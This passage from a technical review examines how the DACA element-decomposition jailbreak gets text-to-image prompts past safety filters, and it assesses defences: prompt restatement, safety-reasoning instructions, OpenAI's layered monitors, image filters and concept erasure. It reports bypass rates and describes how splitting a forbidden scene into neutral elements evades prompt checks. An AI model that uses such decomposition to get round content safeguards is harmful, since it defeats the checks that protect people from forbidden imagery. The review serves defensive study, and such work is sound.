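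Stable Diffusion XL appears in both re-tests, with bypass rates of 100% in 2024 and 34% or 59% in 2026. The rate fell because Li and colleagues put a filter in front of the generator, which had not itself become stricter. No commercial service appears in both, so the rise from 84% on DALL·E 3 to 93% on GPT-image-2 does not show that OpenAI relaxed its checks.

DALL·E 3 allows the best comparison over time because three teams tested DACA on it. The bypass rate was 75% in Deng and Chen's test with GPT-4, 84% in the 2024 re-test and 65% in the 2025 comparison. The 2025 figure comes from only 40 requests, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 79%. The three results agree reasonably well, given that the tests used different requests.

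Neither re-test reports how often the original, unaltered requests would have succeeded on the same systems, so their figures do not show how much DACA added. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) includes this control. On one set of requests, across seven recent image models, DACA succeeded 26% to 40% of the time, and the unaltered requests succeeded 24% to 34% of the time. DACA never added more than six percentage points. On the model where it reached 40%, the unaltered requests succeeded 34% of the time, so without the control, DACA would have seemed far more effective than it was. That test concerned harmful text written inside a picture, for which splitting up a scene is of little use, so the small gain does not carry over to scenes like Anna's party.

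## Defences that rebuild the request before judging it

DACA turns a short request into a long description that never mentions what the picture is about. To reverse this, several research teams have proposed having a model restate the prompt as a plain account of what the finished picture would show, and having the filter judge that restatement. Anna's prompt, which describes five people, a sofa and a strip of coloured letters, might become "friends surprise a woman at home", which a filter could easily match to the ban on surprise parties.

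Let R(x) be the restatement of a prompt x, and let J be the judge. The prompt filter F from the earlier service rule is then

F(x) = J(R(x)).

The restatement R(x) contains no evidence about the request that was not already in the original prompt x, so a perfect judge would do just as well with x. Real judges are imperfect, and a restatement can help them by spelling out a relation that the neutral wording only implied and by looking more like their training examples.

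The extra step can also go wrong in two ways. If the restatement omits the forbidden part, the judge never receives it, but the generator still draws the full prompt. If the restating model infers too much, it can make a harmless request look forbidden, for example by saying that friends looking for an earring behind a sofa are hiding there. Suppose the model states the forbidden meaning for 90% of split requests, and the judge recognises 90% of those. The filter then catches 81% of split requests, plus any that the judge recognises from an incomplete restatement.

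*GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents an early defence of this kind. A language model turns the numbers from the generator's text encoder back into ordinary language. A word list and a classifier then check the result, according to the 2024 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which describes the method as aimed at ungrammatical prompts. If a nonsense string stands for "party", the translation should contain that word or something close to it. DACA's prompts are already in ordinary language, so a faithful translation might be just as neutral as the original. To catch them, the model has to work out what the elements depict together.

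### Summarising 940 prompts

Cooper, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2024), in *Finding a Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, tested summaries as a defence against DACA itself. They combined the 100 forbidden requests that Deng and Chen had published with 900 prompts that they treated as harmless. The 900 came from *DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1.8 million prompts that people had typed on Stable Diffusion's public chat server.

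GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote all the forbidden requests and half of the harmless ones using DACA's procedure. Of these 550 rewrites, 58 failed, and the researchers set aside two more prompts as examples, which left 940 prompts. Because many harmless prompts also had DACA's wordy style, a filter could not do well just by flagging that style.

The researchers summarised every prompt twice, once with a small model trained on chat conversations and once with GPT-4o. They instructed GPT-4o to make each summary resemble the prompt as it was before it was rewritten.

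They also compared two classifiers. They trained a version of DistilBERT further on half of the prompts, and gave GPT-4o only one forbidden and one harmless example. Each model classified 235 test prompts in their original form and in both summarised forms.

Cooper and colleagues report percentages, but the counts can be worked out from them. All their recall figures are possible if the test set has 24 forbidden prompts, but not if it has 23 or 25. The remaining 211 prompts are harmless. In the table, "original" means the prompt without a summary.

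| Classifier | Text judged | Forbidden prompts caught, of 24 | Harmless prompts flagged, of 211 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Original | 22 | 1 | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| Trained classifier | Small model's summary | 24 | 1 | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| Trained classifier | GPT-4o's summary | 24 | 3 | 89% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | Original | 23 | 46 | 33% | 96% | 49% |
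| GPT-4o | Small model's summary | 18 | 4 | 82% | 75% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o's summary | 19 | 4 | 83% | 79% | 81% |

The paper reports 94% accuracy for the trained classifier with GPT-4o's summaries, but the counts, precision and recall together imply 99%. The 94% is probably a misprint, and the researchers may have copied the F1 score into the accuracy column.

### A gain of two prompts

With the small model's summaries, the trained classifier's F1 rose from 94% to 98%, the best result in the study. It caught two more forbidden prompts, with the same number of false alarms. This is weak evidence, because if the summaries made no difference and each change was equally likely to go either way, both would favour the summaries one time in four. Even a perfect score on 24 prompts is compatible with a true recall as low as 86%, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval.

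The ranking of the two summarisers depends on a single label. When GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote a harmless prompt for a film still, it added a character firing a gun. The trained classifier flagged GPT-4o's summary of this prompt but passed the other two versions. Cooper and colleagues counted the flag as a false alarm, although they acknowledge in their error analysis that the label should have changed to "inappropriate". Correcting it would give an F1 of about 96% with either summariser and 92% without one.

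The trained classifier's 94% without summaries may be the more important result, because it suggests that a small classifier can catch most DACA prompts after training on enough of them. However, the training and test prompts came from the same list of 100 forbidden requests, and the same language model rewrote them. The classifier might be worse at recognising prompts rewritten by a different model.

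The forbidden and harmless prompts came from different sources, so they also differed in ways unrelated to safety. Wang and colleagues found that people on the chat server often used artists' names and phrases such as "highly detailed". Some of this wording remains after DACA rewrites a prompt, as the painter's name does in the harmless example that the researchers set aside. The classifier may therefore have learned partly to recognise where a prompt came from.

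The researchers' own check of the classifier's decisions makes this more plausible. They used LIME, which estimates how much each word in a text contributed to a decision, and two people judged whether the most influential words made sense. In one case, the classifier correctly flagged a forbidden prompt, but the most influential word was "Today". The original prompts accounted for 47% of the explanations rated poor, and GPT-4o's summaries for 40% of those rated high, whereas each of the three forms would account for a third if the form made no difference. Summaries may therefore help the classifier use more relevant words, but the check covered only about 24 prompts in each form.

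### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Summaries changed GPT-4o's results far more. With its own summaries, its F1 rose from 49% to 81%. The 31% improvement reported in the abstract is in percentage points, and the relative gain is about 63%.

The whole gain came from fewer false alarms, which fell from 46 to 4. GPT-4o caught fewer forbidden prompts, 19 instead of 23, so its recall fell from 96% to 79%. This might be better for a service that was annoying its users with refusals, but it would be worse for one mainly concerned with DACA.

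DACA may have caused many of the original false alarms. In the harmless example that the researchers set aside, it turned a couple walking in the snow into two named people and stated their race and sex. GPT-4o may have taken such labels as a sign of discriminatory content, and a summary would often leave them out. This is a guess, because Cooper and colleagues do not report how many of the false alarms involved rewritten prompts.

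Some alarms may also have been correct. Wang and colleagues found sexual and violent pictures in their collection that the chat server's filter and moderators had missed, and Cooper and her co-authors did not relabel the prompts. But automatic detectors flagged only a small share of the collection as unsafe, so correct alarms probably don't account for most of the 46.

The summary itself caused at least one of the misses. GPT-4o had correctly flagged a prompt that referred to racial segregation, but the summary left the segregation out, so GPT-4o passed it. The researchers treat this as a change in the correct label, since the summary was harmless. For an image service it would still be a failure, because the generator would draw from the full prompt.

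A service could avoid that mismatch by giving the generator the summary instead. The judge and the generator would then work from the same text, and anything missing from the summary could appear in the picture only if the generator added it. Users would lose much of the detail they had asked for, which would be a serious drawback for an illustrator.

Checking both versions does not solve the problem either. If GPT-4o blocked a prompt whenever it flagged the original or the summary, it would catch at least 23 of the 24 forbidden prompts but still raise all 46 false alarms. If it blocked a prompt only when it flagged both, it would raise at most 4 false alarms but catch at most 19 of the forbidden prompts.

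### What the false alarms mean in ordinary use

About one in ten test prompts was forbidden. Suppose only one in 1,000 prompts on a real service is forbidden, as in the earlier example with surprise parties. The next table applies the error rates from the test to 100,000 prompts, 100 of them forbidden.

| Classifier | Text judged | Forbidden prompts caught | Harmless prompts refused | Share of refusals that are correct |
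|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Original | 92 | 473 | 16% |
| Trained classifier | Small model's summary | 100 | 473 | 17% |
| Trained classifier | GPT-4o's summary | 100 | 1,420 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | Original | 96 | 21,779 | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | Small model's summary | 75 | 1,894 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o's summary | 79 | 1,894 | 4% |

Without summaries, GPT-4o would refuse more than a fifth of all harmless prompts, too many for any commercial service to accept. Using its own summaries would prevent 91% of those false refusals, but it would still refuse 24 harmless prompts for every forbidden one it caught. The best combination in the test would refuse almost five harmless prompts for every forbidden one it caught.

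These projections are rough. The figure of 473 comes from one false alarm among 211 prompts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 2,600 refusals per 100,000 prompts. Nearly half of the harmless test prompts had also gone through DACA and were much longer than the prompts most people write. Wang and colleagues found that lengths of around 6 to 12 tokens were the most common. If DACA's style caused most of the false alarms, an ordinary user would face fewer refusals than the table suggests, and someone who writes long, careful descriptions might face more.

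### Why summarised prompts still passed in another test

Deng and Chen reached almost the opposite conclusion about summaries. In the last version of their paper, they report that summarised DACA prompts still passed the safety filters more than 95% of the time, although the summaries lost some visual detail. They give only this figure and leave a systematic study for later.

The two results are compatible because the tests used different filters. Deng and Chen were concerned with the filters of commercial services, which they could not change. Cooper and her co-authors trained their best classifier on summaries of DACA prompts, so it could learn to recognise them. A service that only puts a summariser in front of its existing filter doesn't get the benefit of that training.

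The choice of prompts probably mattered too. A pass rate above 95% is much higher than the 76.6% that the best rewriting model achieved against DALL·E 3 in the one-time test, but close to several of the rates for re-used prompts. Deng and Chen may therefore have summarised prompts that had already passed, in which case their figure means that a summary seldom turned a pass into a refusal.

Cooper and colleagues kept every successful rewrite without checking whether an image service would accept it. They used GPT-3.5-turbo for the rewriting, and in Deng and Chen's test, DALL·E 3 blocked about 45% of the prompts that model wrote. Some of the 24 forbidden test prompts were therefore probably easy to catch, because the rewriting had left something suspicious in them.

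The summaries may also have differed. A summariser can shorten Anna's prompt to "a woman opens a door and four people stand up behind a sofa", which is accurate but as neutral as the original. "Friends surprise a woman on her birthday" is about as long and reveals the purpose. GPT-4o had instructions to recover the original request, which encourages the second kind of summary. The small model had no such instructions, yet the trained classifier scored best on its summaries. That classifier may have learned, as an untrained filter could not, that certain neutral summaries tend to come from forbidden requests.

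GPT-4o had seen only one forbidden example but caught 18 or 19 of the 24 summarised prompts, far more than the 5% or less expected from Deng and Chen's figure. Training on DACA therefore cannot be the only reason for the difference. GPT-4o only had to classify prompts, and the researchers did not risk losing customers if it refused too many. A commercial filter may need much stronger evidence before it blocks a prompt.

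Deng and Chen also object that if a user supplies the description one sentence at a time, a summary of any single message will contain only part of it. A service can largely avoid this by storing the conversation and restating everything the user has requested so far.

### Asking the model to think about the result

*Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence for services in which a language model talks with the user and produces the picture. The defence adds an instruction for the model to describe the picture it is about to make and decide whether making it would be safe. It needs no training or separate filter. According to the abstract, it stops more than 95% of attacks.

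An earlier version of the paper, *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Editing Step by Step* (2024), breaks that figure down. The researchers chose 40 cases that had got past all four models in their study and repeated them with three different instructions. The table shows the percentage of cases each model then refused.

| Instruction | GPT-4V | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Average |
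|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the picture | 3 | 0 | 55 | 48 | 26 |
| Decide whether it is safe | 90 | 95 | 93 | 98 | 94 |
| Do both | 93 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 97 |

Asking the two OpenAI models to describe the picture barely increased their refusals. GPT-4o described all 40 pictures and then made them. Nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a decision about safety. Across the four models, asking for the decision alone led to about 150 refusals in 160 attempts, and adding the description led to about five more.

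Restatement can still be useful, since a model judging whether a picture is safe probably works out what the picture will show, even if it doesn't write this down. But the result shows that a model can have an accurate description and still not apply the rules. If Anna's image service described "friends jumping out to surprise a woman" and then drew the scene, the failure would be in the judging step.

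The test is weak evidence of how well the models judged requests, because it included no harmless ones. A model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The researchers also repeated only cases that had previously succeeded, so every model started with a refusal rate of 0%. Some of those cases might have failed on a second attempt even without a new instruction, and rerunning them unchanged would have shown how many.

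Wang and colleagues could not change the services' own hidden instructions, so they added theirs after the user's request. A provider would have to place the instruction where users could not remove it. The researchers also concede that describing every picture before making it is inefficient.

### Target, action and details

*When the Editing Intent Is Split* (Ye, Fan and colleagues, October 2026) tests restatement for image editing in more detail and, unlike the previous study, includes harmless requests. The model uses everything the user supplies to infer the target of the edit, the action, and the details of the intended result. It then predicts what the edited picture would show and decides whether it is acceptable.

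Suppose a user uploads a photograph of Anna opening her front door and asks for changes to the living room behind her. A model asked for a general restatement might write "add people to the room", which is true but sounds harmless. If it has to fill in three fields, it might give "the space behind the sofa" as the target, "add" as the action, and "four friends hiding from Anna" as the details. The details field makes it harder to leave out that the friends are hiding from Anna, which is what breaks the ban.

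Ye and colleagues tested the three-part check on 766 unsafe editing requests, and it rejected 93.1% of them. A version that used the same decision rules but asked for one general restatement rejected 86.3%. The three-part check took an average of 4.37 seconds per request, only 0.35 seconds longer than the general version. A much simpler check, which restated only the words it could find and ignored the parts of a request that were not in words, rejected 4.1%.

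The three-part check also reduced the number of harmful pictures. Without it, the open editing model Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 produced the intended edit in a clearly harmful form for 54.3% of the unsafe requests. With it, the model did so for 2.35% (18 of 766).

The strict version of the three-part check rejected 93.1% of the unsafe requests, but it also refused 89 of 100 harmless ones. The researchers wrote the harmless requests by keeping the pictures and format of the unsafe ones and replacing the requested change. They also tried a relaxed version of the check and compared both versions with an earlier check by another team, which has the model infer the user's intention without dividing it into parts.

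| Check | Setting | Unsafe requests rejected | Harmless requests refused, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier check | Original | 68.4% | 56 |
| General restatement | Original | 86.3% | not reported |
| Three-part check | Original | 93.1% | 89 |
| Earlier check | Relaxed | 48.7% | 45 |
| Three-part check | Relaxed | 66.8% | 40 |

In its original setting, the three-part check barely distinguished unsafe requests from harmless ones. It refused 93% of the unsafe requests and 89% of the harmless ones. With only 100 harmless requests, the gap of four percentage points could easily be due to chance.

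The decision rules explain much of this. They required the model not to assume that the user had permission or a good purpose, and to refuse unless it was confident that the result was definitely safe. Very few edits to a photograph of a stranger can meet that standard. Under the relaxed rules, missing information about permission was not enough reason to refuse, and the three-part check rejected about two thirds of the unsafe requests and 40 of the harmless ones. The check can distinguish between the two, but it would still make an editing service very frustrating.

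The comparison between 93.1% and 86.3% also omits false refusals. The extra 52 rejections might mean that three separate fields help the model understand a request, or only that they make it more likely to refuse. If the general version had refused 75 of the harmless requests, it would have separated the two groups better than the three-part check did. The relaxed setting gives better evidence for the three-part format, because the three-part check rejected more unsafe requests than the earlier check and refused slightly fewer harmless ones, although the instructions differed in more than the format.

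Ordinary users would probably not face refusal rates of 40% or 89%, because the harmless requests in the test were deliberately similar to the unsafe ones. Most editing requests are much easier to recognise as innocent, so a service would also need to know the check's false refusal rate on everyday requests.

*VPA-Guard* (2026) describes a related defence for models that turn pictures into videos. It uses past cases to try to make the restatement more accurate, comparing the user's picture and text with a store of known attack patterns to infer what the user's marks on the picture are for. No fixed store can cover every new attack, so another model reviews the failure whenever an unsafe video gets through. The defence aims to distinguish harmful edits from ordinary ones, which the strict three-part check failed to do.

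None of these later tests used DACA prompts. They support the idea that a model can recover a meaning the user has spread over several parts, but their rejection rates don't show how often the defences would reject DACA prompts.

### When the rewriting model refuses

DACA can also fail before the image service receives anything, because the language model that rewrites the request has its own rules. The attacker has to show this model the forbidden request to have it split into elements, so the model can judge the request without reconstructing it.

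Cooper and colleagues report that 58 of 550 rewrites (11%) failed, either because GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected the request as too sensitive or because it could not fit the request into DACA's template. They do not report how many failed for each reason.

Judging by the reconstructed counts, refusals of forbidden requests were probably not the main cause of the failures. The test set was a quarter of the data and contained 24 forbidden prompts, so the whole set probably contained about 96. The researchers had started with 100 and set one aside, so only about three forbidden prompts would have failed, compared with about 55 harmless ones. A prompt that consists of a landscape and a list of painting styles has no characters or actions to extract, so the template may not have suited it.

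This estimate is uncertain because the test set may have contained more than its share of forbidden prompts. With a random split, the full set could plausibly have had as few as 70 forbidden prompts. About half of the 58 failures would then have involved forbidden requests, and GPT-3.5 Turbo would have blocked or mishandled more than a quarter of them.

Such failures also affect how to read success rates. If 11% of forbidden requests fail during rewriting and 60% of the remaining prompts pass the image service, the overall bypass rate is about 53%. A study that leaves out the failed rewrites would report 60%.

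Refusal by the rewriting model is limited as a defence because the image service usually does not control that model. In Deng and Chen's test, all six rewriting models produced prompts that DALL·E 3 accepted, so if one had refused, an attacker could have used another. Refusal is more useful when one company provides both models and the user rewrites the request and generates the image in the same conversation. The company can then consider the original request when it judges the neutral description.

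## What deployed services check, and when

ChatGPT is set up this way. Its language model responds to the user and passes requests to an image generator, and OpenAI runs both. The company has publicly described its safeguards since DALL·E 3, so we can work out what each check could detect from Anna's prompt.

### DALL·E 3 and the rewritten prompt

In 2023, OpenAI protected DALL·E 3 with word lists, classifiers and the language model that rewrote each prompt. That model could also refuse a request, and the service then returned an error. OpenAI did not publish the detailed design of these safeguards, so Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) investigated them from the outside in *Exposing the Guardrails*. They timed the responses, which can reveal the stage at which a service refuses a prompt, and compared DALL·E 3 with DALL·E 2.

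The researchers sent 84 hostile prompts to both systems. Both accepted 47 and both rejected 18, but DALL·E 2 alone rejected 8 and DALL·E 3 alone rejected 11. DALL·E 3 may have accepted the 8 because OpenAI had changed the filter, or because DALL·E 3's language model had removed the offending words before the old filter checked the prompts. To find out which, the researchers took 100 of the most problematic rewritten prompts from DALL·E 3's responses and entered them in DALL·E 2, which rejected 23. The old filter would have stopped those 23 in DALL·E 3 too, so OpenAI had evidently not carried it over unchanged.

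Villa and colleagues conclude that DALL·E 2 relied on word lists and similar filters, while DALL·E 3's language model also softened harmful prompts as it rewrote them. A plain request for a surprise party might become a request for a dinner with friends. Anna's prompt gives the model much less to soften, because the user has already removed the suspicious wording. The rewriting could even help the user, because the model's main task was to add detail for a better picture, and it might recognise the scene and add that the friends are hiding.

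The researchers propose six countermeasures against the timing leak and the prompts that got through. More broadly, they advise making the safeguards consistent across the system, since the language model and the generator's text encoder can interpret the same prompt differently. They also describe a more sophisticated image filter that judges the picture together with the prompt. With Anna's prompt, the text would add little to what the picture already shows.

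### From GPT-4o to ChatGPT Images 2.5

In March 2025, OpenAI added image generation to its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a system that accepts pictures as well as text and uses everything the model has learned. Unlike DALL·E, it is autoregressive (OpenAI, 2025), so it produces a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces a sentence.

This both hinders and helps element decomposition. A model that knows what surprise parties look like is better at recognising one in Anna's prompt, but also better at drawing it. Users can also supply some elements as pictures, which a text-only filter would not examine.

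ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September 2026, checks a request at several points. First, a language model compares the request with OpenAI's policy and can refuse it before it reaches the generator. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then checks everything the image tool receives and, later, the finished picture. It can interpret both text and pictures, and OpenAI has trained it to reason about a prompt's intent. The table shows how these checks apply to Anna's prompt.

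| Check | When it happens | What it can learn from Anna's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check by a language model | Before the request reaches the generator | All the elements, in neutral words |
| Monitor, input | Before generation | The same elements, plus any photograph the user uploads |
| Monitor, output | After generation, before the user gets the picture | The elements in their places, as a viewer would see them |
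| Account review | Afterwards | Any pattern in the user's requests over time |

OpenAI does not say whether the policy check considers earlier messages in the conversation. Without those messages, both checks before generation have to infer a relation from neutral text, although a large model should do this better than a small classifier.

Account review can take longer than the checks on each request. OpenAI combines automated systems with human reviewers and suspends some accounts when it detects continuing misuse, but describes such suspensions only for biological misuse. In principle, reviewers could use the same approach to identify someone whose neutral prompts keep producing pictures that the output monitor blocks. A single successful prompt would leave no such pattern, and the user would already have the picture by the time a reviewer found the prompt.

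Microsoft's *MAI Image 2.6 Model Card* also describes filters for both prompts and outputs, and warns that people should assume an image generator can produce harmful pictures despite the filtering of its training data. Deng and Chen had expected the extra cost and delay to discourage services from having a capable model check finished pictures, but this has not happened at OpenAI, at least.

### What OpenAI's tests measured

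OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. It sorted the results into safe pictures, blocked attempts and unsafe pictures that no check would have stopped. The table gives the percentages for Sunburst, one of the two versions of Images 2.5. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives blocked attempts as a share of all blocked attempts and unsafe pictures.

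| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture not blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 | 99 |
| Hate | 87.7 | 11.9 | 0.36 | 97 |
| Violence and gore | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 | 96 |
| Extremism | 84.6 | 15.4 | 0.00 | 100 |
| Self-harm | 76.6 | 22.3 | 1.13 | 95 |
| Political | 90.4 | 9.2 | 0.35 | 96 |
| Abuse | 72.9 | 25.4 | 1.69 | 94 |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 | 78 |
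| Other | 74.5 | 23.9 | 1.64 | 94 |
| All | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 | 95 |

Outside the sexual category, most of the prompts OpenAI wrote to produce unsafe pictures produced safe ones. In the 2026 re-test, GPT-image-2 also produced safe pictures for most of DACA's prompts. The low overall rate of unsafe pictures is therefore due in good part to what the generator draws, as well as to the checks.

The last column is a generous estimate of how well the checks work, because OpenAI counts every blocked prompt as a prevented unsafe picture, even though some of those prompts might have produced a safe picture.

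Even so, the system handled sexual content much better than wrongdoing. The percentages are consistent with 193 sexual prompts, of which the system blocked 172 and let one unsafe picture through, and 245 wrongdoing prompts, of which it blocked 25 and let 7 unsafe pictures through. These counts are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 78% for wrongdoing runs from about 60% to 91%, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Crime was also one of the categories in which DACA's prompts most often got past DALL·E 3.

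The perfect result for extremism is less informative. It appears to come from only 39 prompts, so the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 9%.

Three features of the test limit what it can tell us about element decomposition:

- OpenAI puts attempts to evade the rules in the "other" category, together with religious figures, compromising pictures of real people and several other things, so they have no figure of their own.
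- An automated judge labelled the results. If the judge missed the combined meaning of a picture just as the monitor did, the picture would count as safe.
- The card gives no false refusal rate, and all the prompts aimed at forbidden pictures, so nobody can calculate one from the results.

Sunburst, the newer system, produced safe pictures slightly more often than Images 2.0 (77.0% against 75.2%) and blocked slightly fewer attempts (21.9% against 23.1%). Both changes were statistically significant, but the fall in unsafe pictures, from 1.64% to 1.09%, was not. The first two changes might mean that Sunburst refuses fewer requests unnecessarily, but only a test with harmless prompts could confirm this.

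OpenAI released a newer version, Images 2.6, in November 2026. Arab 48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026) reports the results from its system card. On 3,077 difficult prompts, the safeguards failed to block unsafe pictures in 1.72% of the results from Sunburst and 2.14% of those from Flare, the faster version. The rates in the previous card were lower, at 1.09% and 1.41%, but OpenAI found no statistically significant overall difference between the two generations. If the earlier test also had about 3,000 prompts, a rise from 1.09% to 1.72% would normally be significant. The older model therefore probably did worse on the new prompts than on its own test set, and the figures in the two cards are not directly comparable.

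### Why the finished picture is harder to disguise

A user trying to get past a prompt filter can replace any word that gives the scene away. They have much less freedom to change the picture, because it has to show what they wanted. If Anna's friends are visibly hiding as she opens the door, a viewer can recognise the surprise, and in principle an image filter can too. Changing the scene enough to get past the image filter may also make it unrecognisable to a human viewer.

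An image filter also doesn't have to block a prompt just because it might produce a forbidden picture. If Anna's prompt produces a picture of five people having a quiet dinner, the service can deliver that picture. This matters because most DACA prompts that passed the filters in the 2026 re-test never produced a picture that the detectors flagged.

In Zhang and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, both text filters stopped more of the unaltered requests than either image filter did. They argue that risk is easier to identify in a prompt, where it usually depends on particular words or phrases, than in a picture, where the visual signs are more varied and complex. But element decomposition removes the words and phrases that gave the text filters this advantage, while the visual signs have to stay in the image.

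### Half a billion pictures a day

Checking every picture is a large undertaking. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion pictures a week with ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API, which is about 6,600 a second. If each check took a tenth of a second, about 660 would have to run at once on average, and more at busy times.

Filtering the image also makes the user wait longer. The fastest setting of Images 2.6 can produce a picture in about six seconds. If the image filter took 4.37 seconds, as Ye and colleagues' three-part check did for an editing request, the total wait would rise by 73%, to more than ten seconds.

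A service could reduce the cost by running a small classifier on every picture and sending only the doubtful ones to a larger model. This would work well for nudity, which a small classifier can recognise. It would work less well for pictures like the one of Anna's party, which most need the larger model. The small classifier would detect only a sofa, a cake and five people, so it would often not flag such pictures as doubtful.

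False refusals also matter at this scale. An image filter that wrongly blocked one harmless picture in a thousand would block about 4 million of them a week.

### A detector that knows what to look for

Existing image filters covered only some of the benchmark's risk categories, so Zhang and colleagues used a model that can interpret pictures as their judge. For each prompt, they gave the model a description of the risky details that reviewers had recorded and asked whether a new picture contained them. The model had 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small by current standards, but its average accuracy was 91.8%, well above that of the existing detectors.

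The description makes the task much easier. Without it, a model checking the picture of Anna would have to know that surprise parties are banned, notice the people behind the sofa, connect them with the woman at the door and decide that the scene breaks the rule. The reviewers have already done most of this work, so the model only has to answer a question such as "Are people hiding from the woman who is coming in?"

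A live service does not have such a record for a new prompt. The 91.8% measures how well a small model can confirm a known risk, which is what a benchmark needs. A filter of the same size would probably do worse at finding an unknown risk. The error rate would also be too high. If the detector wrongly flagged 8.2% of harmless pictures, a service that made 4 billion harmless pictures a week would block 328 million of them.

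The service could check each picture for many known risks, one at a time, but every check would add its own false alarms. Suppose it ran 50 checks on every picture, each with a 2% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless one. If the errors were independent, the chance of a harmless picture being flagged at least once would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

Knowing what to look for is more useful against attacks the service has already seen. After discovering an attack prompt that works, an operator could record the visible signs in its picture and check for them in pictures made from similar prompts. Blocking the exact prompt would stop only identical copies, but the visible signs would also appear in pictures made from reworded versions.

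For a new prompt, a language model could generate the question for the image filter. Given Anna's prompt, it might flag a possible surprise party and have the filter check whether the friends are hiding. This would combine restatement with a check on the picture, and a mistaken flag would not necessarily lead to a refusal, because the picture could disprove it. The method would still fail if the language model did not flag the party.

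### When one picture is not enough

Images 2.6 can also make short animations (GIFs), which create a new problem for image filters. Arab 48 reports OpenAI's warning that an animation can break the rules through its movement or frame order, even when no single frame does.

Harmless frames can break a rule through how they relate over time, just as harmless concepts can become unacceptable together. Suppose three frames show friends crouching behind a sofa, Anna opening the door, and everyone standing around a cake. In that order, they show a surprise party. In reverse, they could show Anna leaving after dinner and her friends searching for a lost earring. A filter that checks each frame separately would give both animations the same result.

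Arab 48 reports that OpenAI has added safeguards for animations, some stricter than those for still pictures, but that the company considers violations involving movement difficult to detect. Pasting an animation's frames into one large picture for checking would preserve their order, but it may not work well. GPT-5.4 caught fewer harmful sets of pictures when Lv and colleagues gave it each set as a composite than when they gave it the pictures separately.

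A filter may also need to check still pictures as a set, because the thinking mode that OpenAI introduced with Images 2.0 can make several from one prompt.

For other pictures, the harm depends on how they are used, which the service cannot see. A realistic picture of a mayor at a party on an evening when she said she was working may be harmless as an illustration for a novel, but it is a deception as supposed evidence in a news story. Even a perfect image filter could not separate the two uses, because the pixels are the same. A service could forbid all realistic pictures of politicians, but it would then also refuse the novelist.

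OpenAI says the greater realism of Images 2.5 makes convincing fakes a particular risk. Besides its filters, it uses C2PA, an industry standard, to add information about a picture's origin to the file, and it adds SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. These measures can help a newspaper or social network discover that an AI system made the picture, which is useful when the harm depends on people believing it is a photograph. They don't prevent anyone from making or posting it.

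### The EU ban on intimate imagery and child abuse material

An EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material applies from 2 December 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A prompt filter is not enough to prevent such pictures, because neutral wording does not change what a picture shows. A provider also needs to check the output and any photograph a user uploads for editing, since an ordinary photograph of a real person may be one of the elements of the request. Image filters work best on sexual content, but they cannot determine whether an adult consented to an intimate picture. Where consent matters and the provider cannot verify it, the safest rule is to refuse all intimate pictures of recognisable people. Specialised tools also exist for child sexual abuse material. In November 2026, OpenAI published a model card for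 a classifier that detects it in images, with guidance on building the classifier into a wider child safety system.

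## Removing forbidden combinations from the generator

Prompt filters and image filters leave the image generator unchanged, so it can still draw a forbidden picture when they fail. A developer can also try to alter the generator itself so that it cannot draw the picture, however the user describes it. Researchers usually call this concept erasure, because most methods remove a single concept, such as nudity or a cartoon character.

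There are three common kinds of method. Guidance leaves the model unchanged but steers each drawing step away from a list of forbidden words. Weight editing calculates new values for the part of the model that connects prompt words with regions of the picture, so that a forbidden word produces something harmless. Fine-tuning trains the model further until it stops drawing the forbidden thing on request.

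### Nine methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Zhang and colleagues tested three methods of each kind on eight of the 14 categories in their 2025 benchmark. They left out categories such as illegal trade and political metaphors, which depend more on the whole scene, because existing methods target risks with an obvious visual sign.

They tested each method on three tasks. The general task was to suppress explicit pornography, violence, terrifying pictures, and theft and drug crimes all at once. The second task was to suppress cartoon characters, and the third was to suppress politicians. The table gives the risk ratios in percent, and a dash means training failed and left an unusable model.

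| Method | Pornography | Violence | Disturbing | Illegal | Cartoon characters | Politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 74.2 | 85.2 | 73.7 | 82.6 | 91.4 |
| Negative prompt (guidance) | 85.9 | 24.5 | 48.6 | 39.4 | 56.7 | 66.2 |
| SLD (guidance) | 87.4 | 17.9 | 39.1 | 32.2 | 64.6 | 64.4 |
| Safree (guidance) | 87.9 | 23.2 | 47.0 | 34.1 | 54.5 | 67.1 |
| UCE (editing) | 61.8 | 37.5 | 73.0 | 43.9 | 54.5 | 23.9 |
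| RECE (editing) | 39.9 | 20.0 | 51.3 | 29.4 | – | – |
| SPEED (editing) | 67.0 | 36.4 | 79.9 | 51.1 | 85.4 | 20.1 |
| SafetyDPO (fine-tuning) | 46.0 | 18.1 | 30.4 | 31.7 | – | – |
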